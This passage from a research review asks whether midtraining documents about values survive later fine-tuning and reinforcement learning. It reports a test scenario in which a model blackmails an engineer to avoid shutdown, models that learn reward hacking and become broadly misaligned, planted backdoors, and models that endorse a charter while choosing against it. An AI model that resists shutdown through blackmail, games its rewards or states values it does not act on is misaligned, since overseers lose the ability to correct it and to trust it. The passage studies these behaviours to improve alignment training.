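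The smaller set of contrary examples also had the advantage of coming last, so no later training corrected what it taught. The learning rate was ten times higher in fine-tuning than in midtraining, though the rates aren't fully comparable because fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. The contrary examples were also more similar to the test than the documents were, so these runs can't separate the effect of timing from that of similarity. Placing the same 164 assignments among the midtraining documents would separate them.

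Later training data that conflicts with the value documents teaches the model a different answer to the question they addressed. Neutral data contains no answer to that question, so it can weaken the documents' effect only as a side effect of teaching the model something else. The loss therefore tends to be gradual and to depend on the amount of neutral data. Similarly, the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded slowly under general clean training and quickly when the clean examples targeted the planted behaviour.

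### Rules that the examples leave out

Later data can also erode a lesson by covering the same subject but leaving part of it out. Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage, but only five of them decided any of the fine-tuning examples in the stress test. The other two, the weekly limit and a tie-break based on how often a crew had deferred, did appear in the documents.

For this experiment, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that always favoured the charter. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses whether or not they had seen the documents. On the two clauses without demonstrations, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. These gains are too small for a developer who wants such clauses to hold without demonstrations.

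Much of what the documents taught seems to have come from worked cases. About half of the documents applied the rules to a specific voyage, and the rest only described the practice. When Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on only the descriptive documents, followed by ambiguous fine-tuning, it followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with both kinds and 22% for the control. Removing the worked cases for the two undemonstrated clauses also reduced the gain on those clauses.

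A second setting shows the erosion over time. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", an imaginary programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Later coding examples used four of these rules. The team kept only programs that didn't need the other four, so the examples never broke them.

| Model and midtraining | Before coding examples | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
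|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200M tokens | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 40M tokens | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56M tokens | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, 22M tokens | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |

These rates show how often each model used the four missing rules when a problem called for them. All the models had already trained on general instruction data. Training on around a thousand examples in the same imaginary language then lowered the rates substantially, perhaps because the models learned that Python 4 programs look like the examples. Models trained on more documents lost less. GLM-4.5-Air lost about a third of its score after training on 200 million tokens of documents, and about three quarters after training on 40 million. More documents may therefore protect a lesson against later data that omits it, even when they barely protect it against data that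 contradicts it.

### Endorsing the charter while choosing the cheapest crew

A developer who checked only the models' knowledge and stated values would not have noticed that some had stopped following the charter. Baines and colleagues compared a GLM-4.5-Air model that followed it 90% of the time with one that followed it 13% of the time. The two scored about the same on a multiple-choice quiz about its clauses and listed similar numbers of its criteria when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to put a fairness rule ahead of a cheaper supplier in everyday situations.

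Training with 2% contrary examples had made the second model sensitive to price. When the team set the extra cost of the charter's crew at different levels, the model trained on ambiguous assignments kept following the charter as the cost rose, but the second model followed it much less often at higher costs, which the average of 13% doesn't show.

The training method could also weaken the documents' influence, even without contrary examples. The team tried reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments with a version of Gemma 4 26B that its developer had already post-trained. With ordinary fine-tuning, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points according to the main text, but the full results list 40% against 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning, the difference was about 8 points, and both models usually chose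 the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, the charter documents had a moderate effect, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps.

In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. This shows that it had not simply forgotten the documents, but Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had lost some of the rules or was ignoring them.

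### Evidence that value documents can last

The strongest evidence for persistence comes from Anthropic, which uses such documents in training its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well and explain their reasons. One test puts the model in an invented company where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and did not imitate the test.

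The team then tested whether the improvement would last by giving several versions of a small Claude model the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution documents stayed better aligned than the baseline throughout. Alignment improved further during the run, so the documents and the reinforcement learning complemented each other.

However, Kutasov and colleagues chose training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training reinforced the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's later data was unrelated to the documents, and Baines and colleagues' examples contradicted them. Kutasov and colleagues' documents also described a broad character and gave reasons for its choices, and the later training could reinforce that character in many ways. This fits Baines and colleagues' finding that documents work well when post-training covers the same behaviour.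 Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested something similar. They added documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that learning to cheat later would not teach a model that it was a bad character in general. After midtraining, the models described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning in environments where cheating was rewarded. An inoculation prompt, which gives permission to cheat during the reinforcement learning itself, prevented this in the same setting. Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one, such as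 the link between cheating and bad character. The compassion documents and the shipping charter mostly introduced new associations, so they may have been easier to teach than many safety lessons would be.

Neutral reinforcement learning seems to fall in between. In OpenAI's experiment with mathematics, code and reasoning problems, the model trained on aligned documents scored the same or slightly lower on Tice and colleagues' questions as training continued.

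*Model Spec Midtraining* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case for persistence. Its method trains a model on documents that discuss a specification of how it should behave, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of that behaviour. The documents are meant to influence what the model learns from the demonstrations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested how well the behaviour lasted in two models that Li and colleagues had released, both based on Qwen3-32B. One had been trained on the documents and the demonstrations, and the other only on the demonstrations. When both were trained further on harmless generic examples, the good behaviour was more resistant to washout in the model trained on the documents. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that documents can slow washout under neutral data.

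Baines and colleagues also reproduced the method with conflicting data, using Qwen2.5-32B and a test of harmful actions by AI agents. They replaced some of the good answers in their fine-tuning set of nearly 10,000 examples with answers that violated the specification.

| Examples that violate the specification | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% misaligned | 44% misaligned |
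| 2% | 31% misaligned | 65% misaligned |

The documents helped at both levels. They held up better than the charter documents in the shipping task, probably because the remaining 98% of the examples supported the specification rather than being ambiguous. Even so, a few bad examples had an effect far out of proportion to their share. The table doesn't show whether the documents slowed the damage. Misalignment rose by 25 points with them and 21 without, but the model without documents was already close to its level before any of this training, 67%, so it had little room to get worse.

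The original paper had reported a flatter curve. According to Baines and colleagues, that curve starts at about 50% misalignment for the model with documents, but another figure in the same paper shows 5% for the same condition. They measured 3.3% in the released model, which is close to the lower value. A curve that starts near its maximum would make the method look more robust to bad examples than it is.

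When 20% of the examples violated the specification, the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B reached 67% despite the documents, as high as before training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the examples violated the specification.
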